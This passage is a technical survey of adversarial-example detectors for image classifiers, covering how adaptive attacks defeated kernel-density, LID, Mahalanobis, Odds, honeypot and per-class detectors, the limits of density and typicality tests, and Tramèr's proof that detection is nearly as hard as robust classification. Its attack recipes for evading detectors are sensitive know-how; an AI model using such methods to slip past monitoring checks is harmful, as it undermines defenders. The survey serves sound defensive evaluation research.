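$$|s(I)-s(I_g)|\le K\,\|\phi(I)-\phi(I_g)\|_2 .$$

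The attacker therefore needs only a guide that the detector accepts by a wide margin, and doesn't need to know which density model the defender fitted or where the threshold is.

Caffenet reduces 154,587 input values to 4,096 at this layer, so the attacker has about 38 values to adjust for each one that must match. The attack worked about as well when Sabour and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random orthonormal ones, which suggests that the architecture is partly responsible. But the attack sometimes failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, unless they allowed changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible.

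### Kernel density on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. Against kernel density, they searched for the smallest change that met both goals:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\Big(\ell(x')+\max\big(-\log\hat K(x')-m,\,0\big)\Big).$$

Here $\ell$ is low when the classifier outputs the target label, $\hat K$ is the kernel density estimate, and $m$ is the median of $-\log\hat K$ over the training images. The last term is zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack started with an ordinary adversarial example and adjusted it until the detector accepted it.

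On MNIST, the average $\ell_2$ length of the change rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it, which is large enough for people to start noticing. Whether the attack counts as defeating the detector depends on how large a change is allowed. Joe and colleagues later limited MNIST attackers to an $\ell_2$ length of 2.0, which would rule out the average attack here.

On CIFAR-10, attackers didn't need to target the detector, because 80% of adversarial examples made without regard to it already had a higher density than the original photograph. On the network that Ma and colleagues used, kernel density did much better against the same kind of attack, so Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that the method can't work on CIFAR-10 is too general.

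Carlini and Wagner explain the difference between the datasets by pointing out that kernel density is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's features, and that similar methods were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. This explains the success on MNIST better than the failure on CIFAR-10. The failure may be partly because photographs of trucks vary more in colour, angle and background than handwritten 3s vary in appearance, so being close to other trucks in the representation constrains the pixels less. CIFAR-10 networks are also easier to fool even without a defence, since an undefended one needed an average change of only 0.17.

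Quirks of MNIST can also make a detector look better than it is. One of the ten detectors checked for unusual values in the last principal components, the directions in which images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the border of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and adversarial images in these components disappeared.

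Of the ten detectors, the one most like the adversarial cluster was a network with an eleventh class for adversarial examples, proposed by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues had trained the extra class on adversarial examples for the old network. Joe and colleagues' detector probably holds up better largely because they attack the current network in every round.

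### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues failed to evade LID with an attack designed to lower its score. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took this as a sign that the attack was broken, because it had no limit on how much it could change the image. They traced the problem to LID's use of nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how to change the distances to an image's current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves, so following the gradient doesn't help the attack evade LID.

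They got past LID without using its score. They made adversarial examples that the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence, keeping every change within 0.015 in $\ell_\infty$, about half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The classifier labelled 2% of these images correctly, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The versions of the detector they tested had been trained on other attacks, and Lu and colleagues note that the Carlini-Wagner examples in the training data were low-confidence ones. But LID was still vulnerable to transferred attacks after training on high-confidence examples.

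Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Ma and colleagues' failed attack on LID still shows that a detector can look secure because its score is hard to optimise, even when simpler attacks would evade it.

### Likelihoods and fixed centres

By 2020, most designers of defences were testing them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and found a better attack on every one. Nearly all thirteen had already been tested against adaptive attacks, and four resemble the detectors in this literature.

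The first is a generative classifier, which estimates how probable the input is under each class and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. It combines three networks, four scores and random sampling, which makes its output hard to attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the whole defence operates on features from an ordinary pretrained network. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its features matched those of a real image from another class. The altered images fooled both the classifier and the detector every time at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

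Matching the class scores of a real image also worked against the Odds detector of Roth and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image and checks whether the class scores change more than they should. The detector catches standard PGD attacks because they make the network too confident, and Carlini-Wagner attacks because they stop too close to a decision boundary. Matching avoids both problems. Roth and colleagues had reported that the detector caught 71% of attacks. It caught 10% to 17% of the matched images, and none once the attack also took the noise into account.

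The next defence assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed centres, much as the 2020 detector of Joe and colleagues does. Its original evaluation used attacks on the usual classification loss, which work badly here because the class scores are so far apart. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Fixed centres therefore offer almost no protection by themselves, so the 2020 detector's resistance must come mainly from training against attacks on its centres.

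The fourth defence held up best. It trains a separate detector for each class to accept benign images of that class and reject perturbed images of all the others, in two versions:

| Version | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, checked by the detector for its answer | 30% | 11% |
| Answer taken from the highest-scoring detector | 55% | 37% |

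The results here are for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. The designers' attack on the first version raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector was already highest. If the classifier had chosen a different class, that detector's score was not used, so the attack wasted effort on raising it. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each wrong class in turn and kept the best result. The second version still classified 37% of attacked images correctly, but adversarial training without a detector does better.

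Adversarial training may help these detectors by making representations harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another image's class scores is difficult in an adversarially trained network, and they leave open how well a detector like Odds would work with such a network.

### When the two goals conflict

An attacker who adds a detection term to the loss has to choose its weight $\lambda$, and a bad choice can make a weak detector look strong. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways the attack can fail. It can use its budget to make an image look extremely normal while the classifier still labels it correctly. The gradients of the classification and detection terms can also point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step undoes the last.

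Suppose that the best direction for fooling the classifier is $a=(4,3)$ and the best direction for fooling the detector is $b=(-1,0)$. The combined step is $a+\lambda b=(4-\lambda,\,3)$. It makes progress against the detector only if $\lambda$ is above 4, and against the classifier only if $\lambda$ is below 6.25. The useful range is narrow, and it can shift at every step. Bryniarski and colleagues avoid choosing $\lambda$ by working on one goal at a time and removing the part of the step that affects the other:

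$$a-\frac{a^\top b}{\|b\|^2}\,b=(0,3).$$

A small enough projected step helps to fool the classifier and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Once the image has the target label, the attack switches to fooling the detector while leaving the classifier's output almost unchanged. A simpler variant also alternates between the two goals but skips the projection.

They tested both variants on four detectors that nobody had broken. For the better variant, the table gives the share of targeted attacks that produced the chosen label and escaped detection. Budgets are measured in $\ell_\infty$, and FPR is the false-positive rate.

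| Detector | Original report, budget 0.01 | New attack, 0.01, 5% FPR | New attack, 0.031, 5% FPR | New attack, 0.031, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | up to 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | up to 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The steganalysis detector works on ImageNet pixels and the other three on CIFAR-10. Most attacks get through even when the defender rejects half of all benign images.

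The honeypot detector is also related to the adversarial cluster. Its designers plant small patterns in the training data so that attacks will tend to reproduce the activations those patterns cause, and the detector flags any image with similar activations. This works while attackers use the easiest attack. But the detector only recognises attacks whose activations resemble those of the planted patterns, so an attacker who knows the rule can use a different attack. The 2019 detector of Joe and colleagues shares this weakness.

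Neither variant of the attack is always better. Against dense-layer analysis at a budget of 0.01, the projected version succeeded 37% of the time and the simpler one 83%. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore advise against treating their method as a standard test.

### Medical images

Attackers who know the detector can also succeed in medical imaging, which once looked like an exception. In 2019 Xingjun Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples for medical classifiers were easy to detect from the networks' deep features. In 2021 Qingsong Yao and colleagues defeated detectors of this kind by adding a constraint that kept the attacked image's features within the normal range. The earlier attacks had been easy to detect because of the way standard methods construct them. A network whose features move a long way in response to tiny changes also gives the attacker more control over where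 those features end up.

### What defenders can say in reply

Joe and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is a strong assumption, but approximate knowledge is often enough. Carlini and Wagner evaded kernel density detection on MNIST with the same average change as with full knowledge, even when the attacker had to estimate density separately from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used. For the eleventh-class defence, they trained a substitute network on one half of the training data and attacked a network trained on the other half. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had the extra class. Not knowing the weights more than doubled the change the attacker needed, but the detector increased it by only 4%.

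Detectors create an extra obstacle for attackers who can only query the system. These attackers often train a substitute network on the system's answers, and a detector that rejects some of their queries leaves them with less training data. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested the Odds detector, which fails completely against a fully informed attacker. Against adaptive black-box attacks, it improved the defence by an average of 19.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 2.32% on Fashion-MNIST. The benefit is therefore unreliable, and it depends on the detector being accurate without rejecting too many benign images.

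Detection can also force attackers to make larger changes. The best example among the ten detectors is the dropout test of Feinman and colleagues, which runs the network many times with random units switched off. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed to evade it 60% of the time. Their second attack averaged the loss over many random versions of the network and succeeded 98% of the time, but the average change needed on CIFAR-10 grew about fivefold, to 1.1. People still couldn't see the changes, but Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that they hadn't completely broken. Another detector raised the average change by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, which would make no practical difference.

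The published defeats are also a selected sample, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four of the main attack papers. This makes it hard to estimate what share of all detectors would be defeated. It casts little doubt on the individual defeats, because designers of many of the defences checked them. In the 2020 study, the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

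### What a sound evaluation includes

The attack papers largely agree on what a designer should do before claiming that a detector is secure:

- State the budget, the norm and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues would grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the system. They also reject artificial limits on computing time. The attacks of Bryniarski and colleagues on CIFAR-10 took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.
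- Attack the complete system with a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. This is where the designers of the per-class detectors went wrong. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in 2026 in tests of networks with dummy classes.
- Include representation matching, and attack each wrong class separately.
- Run several different attacks and count an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Reporting the average for each attack hides cases where the attacks succeed on different images.
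- Look for signs that the optimiser is failing. A one-step attack shouldn't beat an iterative one, and random search shouldn't find adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- Report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, use a dataset harder than MNIST, and release the code and the trained model.
- Compare the system with adversarial training alone. Several of the defences in the 2020 study made an adversarially trained network less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak.

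Joe and colleagues did much of this for their 2020 detector, but they reported the results of each attack separately.

No fixed set of attacks can replace adapting the attack to each defence. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and evaluators can't apply it directly to many detectors. Evaluators also have to judge when to stop improving an attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped after reducing accuracy to 11% and 37% for the per-class detectors, because the design was simple, its gradients seemed sound, and doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. They think a much better attack is unlikely but don't rule it out.

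## Would a better density model solve the problem?

A detector may accept an attacked image because it estimates the benign density poorly. It may also accept one because the true benign density at that point is high, in which case a better estimate won't help. Most studies of these failures use outliers that nobody designed to fool the detector, such as photographs from another dataset, but an attacker can search for inputs that exploit either failure.

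### Estimating density in many dimensions

Density is hard to estimate in many dimensions because the training data leave most of the space empty. Cutting each of 20 coordinates at its median gives about a million boxes, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can occupy at most 5% of them. A typical representation has 512 coordinates, so the estimated density depends almost everywhere on the shape the designer assumed.

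A single Gaussian can put its highest density where real data hardly ever occur, as the earlier example of trucks seen from the front and the side suggested. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes such a case. If half the values in a class cluster around −1 and half around +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at 1, although the true density at 0 is about $10^{-21}$. A Gaussian also captures only linear relations between pairs of coordinates, so it misses more complicated dependence.

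*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) compares density models on the representations of an ordinary 18-layer network. The most elaborate is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can be used to compute a density. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the kind of images the 18-layer network was trained on from images in other datasets, which are either similar (near) or very different (far).

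| Density model | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian without correlations | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The better model made a large difference on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it did worse than the simple Gaussian, perhaps because it was too small or needed more training. Even on CIFAR-10, a score based on the nearest training representations did slightly better than the diffusion model, at 0.91 and 0.93. Kernel density uses much the same information as that score, so its low scores are probably due to its settings. None of these tests involved attacks.

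### Outliers with a higher likelihood than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and gives each image an exact likelihood. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 colour values, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image had a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

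A model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of generative model showed the same effect. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and stopping training early wouldn't have either. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so the effect isn't symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap with an approximation. If the outliers $q$ and the training data $p^*$ have the same mean $x_0$, then

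$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb E_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

In a simplified version of Glow, the log density curves downwards around the mean, so data with less variance get a higher likelihood. Images of house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood.

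This might still be an estimation error. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a decomposition that helps to separate the two causes. For benign data $P$, outliers $Q$ and a model $p_\theta$, the average log-likelihood of benign data exceeds that of outliers by

$$\big[H(Q)-H(P)\big]+\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)\big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how varied a distribution is and the divergence KL measures how badly the model fits it. A perfect model makes $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)$ zero but leaves the entropies alone. If the outliers are much less varied than the benign data, they can still have the higher likelihood.

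*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that some researchers nevertheless blame estimation error. They argue that if no image from the CIFAR-10 distribution could be a house number, house numbers have zero true density under that distribution, and a perfect model would reject them all. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) answer in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data gives every image a nonzero density. Zero density is unlikely to help a detector that works on representations anyway, because a good attack moves the representation to a region that real images of the wrong class already occupy.

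### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh also prove that even the exact density doesn't determine which inputs are abnormal. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function $f$ replaces $x$ with $z=f(x)$, then in one dimension

$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Where $f$ stretches the line, the density falls, and where $f$ squeezes it, the density rises. For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$:

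| Point | Density of $x$ | Density of $z=x^2$ | Density of $z=x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.1$ | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| $x=0.9$ | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A detector that rejects the 5% of data with the lowest density rejects $x$ below 0.22 in the original coordinates. With $z=x^4$ it rejects $x$ above 0.97, at the opposite end of the range. With $z=x^2$ every point has the same density, so density gives no basis for rejecting one point rather than another. All three versions contain the same information, since we can recover $x$ from $z$.

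In more dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces $f'(x)$. For nearly any ranking of the inputs, some change of coordinates produces densities in that order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So for detectors with fixed centres, like the one Joe and colleagues built in 2020, even a perfect match between benign representations and the chosen Gaussians wouldn't determine which inputs end up near a centre.

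Rotating or rescaling the coordinates multiplies every density by the same number, so it doesn't change how images rank by density. But a network's layers aren't linear, so the ranking can differ from one layer to another.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but density-based detection may still succeed in a particular representation. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUC if outliers are spread evenly over the space. Even spread may be a sensible default assumption for accidents of an unknown kind, but it's a bad one for attackers, who aim for high-density regions.

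### The most likely point is unusual

In high dimensions, the region of highest density contains almost no data. For a Gaussian in 100 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, the density at the centre is about $5\times10^{21}$ (exactly $e^{50}$) times as high as at a distance of 10. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 100 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. More than 99% of samples lie between 8 and 12 from the centre, and only about one in $10^{15}$ lies within 5. Samples are rare near the centre because it has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{99}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ is almost 10.

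The typical set consists of points whose log density is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of its average. For this Gaussian, they satisfy $\tfrac12\big|\,\|x\|^2-100\,\big|\le\varepsilon$, so they form a shell at a distance of about 10 from the origin.

A detector that rejects only the 1% of benign samples farthest from their class centre has a threshold of about 11.7, so it also accepts the region close to the centre, where benign samples almost never fall. An attack that keeps reducing the distance to the centre will end up there. The effect is noticeable even in ten dimensions. In the earlier example with a threshold of 4.82, only about one benign representation in 5,800 would lie within a distance of 1 from its class centre.

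Something similar seems to have happened in the CIFAR-10 test where the 2020 detector had an AUC of 0.32. Setting a minimum distance as well as a maximum might have caught some of those attacks. But an attacker who knew about the minimum could stop at a distance of 10, which is easier than continuing to 0.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a test. It compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs with that of the training data and rejects the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It failed when the average likelihoods of the new inputs and the training data matched. With a different generative model,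 trained on Fashion-MNIST, it rejected only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters.

Adversarial detection usually has to judge one image at a time. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that typicality had not yet worked for single samples from general distributions. *LACToS* (2026) is more positive, citing evidence that typicality beats likelihood for judging whole images, especially in high dimensions. Neither conclusion covers attackers who choose inputs to look typical. Typicality also depends on the coordinates. In the example above, changing coordinates to $z=x^2$ makes every point perfectly typical.

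### Modelling each class separately

A generative classifier picks the class under which the input is most likely. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a nearly perfect one is not guaranteed to give an attacked image of a dog a low likelihood as a frog, although it models the whole image, including the dog's remaining shape.

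Here is their construction with invented numbers, in 100 dimensions. Class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell at distances between 1 and 1.1 from the origin, with the remaining 1% spread over the ball inside. Class B lies almost entirely farther out, with the remaining 0.1% spread over the same inner ball. If the classes are equally common, a point in the inner ball is ten times as likely to belong to A as to B.

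Suppose a model is perfect except that it spreads class A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. The inner ball makes up only 0.007% of that volume, so the model is nearly right about A. But inside the inner ball, the model treats B as about 14 times as likely as A. An attacker can take almost any member of A and move it inwards by at most 0.1, and the model will classify it as B. The move raises the overall likelihood about fifteenfold, so a detector that flags low likelihood will accept the result.

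A perfect density model would have classified these points correctly, so the mistakes come from estimation error. But this error lowers the average log-likelihood, which training optimises, by only about 0.02. A model's average log-likelihood can therefore improve without removing mistakes that an attacker could use.

Getting the class right also does little to improve the training objective. With ten classes, the label accounts for at most 3.3 bits, while Glow uses more than 10,000 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image. Fetaya and colleagues found that images paired with the most plausible wrong label had almost the same likelihoods as correctly labelled ones.

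Their experiments used a version of Glow with a Gaussian for each class. On MNIST, blends of two digits from different classes were much less likely than real digits. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend of 1,179 pairs of photographs, although its threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of real test images. An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images, but an adaptive boundary attack, which passes through such blends, succeeded on all of them. The boundary attack never succeeded on MNIST.

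To find the cause, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends were again as likely as real images. Variation unrelated to the class seems to outweigh the part of the likelihood that a detector needs. However, Fetaya and colleagues point to a generative classifier by Lukas Schott and colleagues that resists attacks well on MNIST, so the approach can work on simple data.

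### Likelihood ratios and training on attacks

Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates. Here $p$ is the density of benign data and $q$ is the density of the data the detector should reject. A change of coordinates divides both by the same factor at each point, so $p(x)/q(x)$ stays the same. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio at $x=0.1$ would be the same in all three columns.

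*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) uses a background model for $q$, trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the main model's removes much of the influence of plain backgrounds. The AUC for distinguishing Fashion-MNIST from MNIST rose from 0.091 to 0.996.

Such a gain depends on the choice of $q$. *Resultant* (2024) shows that, on average, the ratio separates outliers from benign data better than plain likelihood only if the background model gives the outliers a higher likelihood. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) adds that both models must capture the background equally well.

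For adversarial detection, the natural $q$ is the density of adversarial examples. Detectors that combine their scores with logistic regression already estimate a ratio of this kind. But an attacker can change $q$ by changing the attack. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that outlier detection isn't learnable in general unless something links the outliers to the normal data or limits the possible detectors. A perturbation budget provides a link by requiring every adversarial example to be close to a real image, but it still leaves the attacker many options.

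Training on attacks can also change the representation instead of the density model, which has helped more so far. Joe and colleagues' 2020 detector has a much cruder density model than the Mahalanobis detector but resisted adaptive attacks far better, mainly because of its adversarial training.

### Diffusion scores and batch tests

Many recent methods use a diffusion model's score, which is the gradient of the log density. For a unit Gaussian, the score at $x$ is $-x$, so its length is the distance from $x$ to the centre. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Yoon and colleagues that the length of the score distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones well.

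*SCOPED* (2025) measures typicality by comparing the squared length of the score with the curvature of the log density. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the squared length is $\|x\|^2$ and the total curvature has size 100, so the two match at a distance of 10 from the centre and differ at the centre. In practice, the normal value of this comparison varies with the dataset, the model and the amount of noise, so the method fits a one-dimensional density to the values that benign data produce. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that these values are consistent for normal data and shift for outliers. Both papers deal with ordinary outliers, not attacks.

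Scores, like likelihoods, are vulnerable to attackers who know the detector uses them. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier diffusion-based detector is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use the diffusion model. Its method compares a batch of incoming images, rather than a single image, with a clean reference set. The comparison uses the spread of the classifier's features and how much those features change when random noise is added to each image.

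On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, the test flagged essentially every batch of ten PGD examples. An adaptive attack that also minimised the test's statistic reduced detection to 82%, but the test still flagged over 99% of batches of 20. When the test used only spread, detection on batches of ten fell from 100% to 19% under adaptive attack. An attacker can hide one image's abnormality more easily than a whole batch's, so testing batches is an advantage for a system that monitors traffic.

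However, those batches contained only adversarial images. When 80% of the images in each batch of 50 were clean, the combined test flagged just 35% of batches, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who needs one success can send a single adversarial image among ordinary ones.

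## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting an attack isn't much easier than classifying the attacked image correctly, even though a detector only has to flag the image, without identifying what it shows. Any detector that withstands every attack up to a budget of $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to $\varepsilon/2$, although the classifier may be far too slow to run. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it covers every density model and every representation.

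### From a detector to a classifier

Treat the classifier and its detector as one system $g$, which outputs either a label or $\bot$, meaning "rejected". The system is robust on an image $x$ with label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and outputs either $y$ or $\bot$ for every altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Its robust error with detection is the share of images on which it fails:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(g)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{g(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ \exists\,\hat x:\ d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon,\ g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}\Big].$$

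Unlike the attack success ratio, this measure counts a benign image as an error if the system misclassifies or rejects it, so a system that rejects everything has an error of 100%.

Tramèr turns such a system into a classifier that always answers:

1. Run $g$ on the input $\hat x$. If $g$ outputs a label, return it.
2. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image $x'$ that $g$ accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
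3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose that $g$ is robust on $x$ and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. The search in step 2 has something to find, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon ,$$

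and $g$ gives the label $y$ to every image it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Whichever image the search finds, the answer is right. The new classifier's robust error at $\varepsilon/2$ is therefore no higher than the robust error of $g$ at $\varepsilon$, and it makes no more mistakes on benign images than $g$ does.

The budget halves because the search must reach the original image without reaching any that $g$ might misclassify. If a photograph of a dog is at 0 on a line and $g$ is robust up to a distance of 8, then $g$ answers "dog" or rejects between −8 and 8, but it might accept an image at 9 as a frog. If the attacker moves the photograph to 4, a search from 0 to 8 can return only "dog". If the attacker moves it to 6, a search wide enough to reach the original also reaches 9 and might return "frog". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors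 can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the converse by building a detector from a classifier that withstands attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. An attacker who alters an image by $\varepsilon$ can get a wrong label past it only if every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered image has the same wrong label. But the point halfway back to the original is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both images, so the classifier still labels it correctly and the detector rejects the altered image. However, the detector also rejects every benign image on which the classifier isn't robust.

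Apart from running time, then, detection is easier by a factor of two in the budget. Some known limits on robust classifiers carry over in the same way. If no classifier can get its robust error below some level at $\varepsilon$, no detector can do so at $2\varepsilon$. (The paper prints $\varepsilon/2$ at this point, but the theorem gives $2\varepsilon$.)

### Checking a published claim

The theorem lets us check whether a detector's claimed robust accuracy is believable by comparing it with what the best classifiers achieve at half the budget. By Tramèr's calculation, the results that Lee and colleagues reported for their Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 amount to a robust accuracy of at least 81% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 20/255. If so, there is a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255.

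RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers the figure when someone finds a better attack. In April 2026 its best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, which is easier than 10/255. That classifier is a very large network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses an ordinary network, would have to beat that classifier by more than seven percentage points at the harder budget. But when Joe and colleagues tested the detector, adaptive attacks got past it every time.

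Even the leaderboard's figures can be too high. The second-placed entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a better attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Progress has still been substantial, as the original network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. Scores are much lower on harder datasets. The best result RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 42.66%.

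Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. Most papers didn't report robust error with detection, so Tramèr estimated it by adding up three kinds of failure. The sum counts some images twice, so the papers' claims may have implied even higher robust accuracy than Tramèr estimated. For example, one detector had 5% classification errors, missed 19% of attacks and rejected 20% of benign images, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2.

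For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows five of the 14, including several that appeared earlier:

| Detector | Budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density with dropout, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
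| LID, MNIST | $\ell_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Extra class for attacks, MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Odds, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims are inflated mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case, which is more than some designers, such as LID's, meant to claim. In their case, the test mainly shows how far the reported figures are from a measure of security, rather than exposing a false claim.

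Passing the test doesn't show that a detector is robust, since the Odds detector passed and later failed completely against an adaptive attack. The 2020 detector of Joe and colleagues also passes, because existing classifiers do better than it on CIFAR-10 even at the full attack budget.

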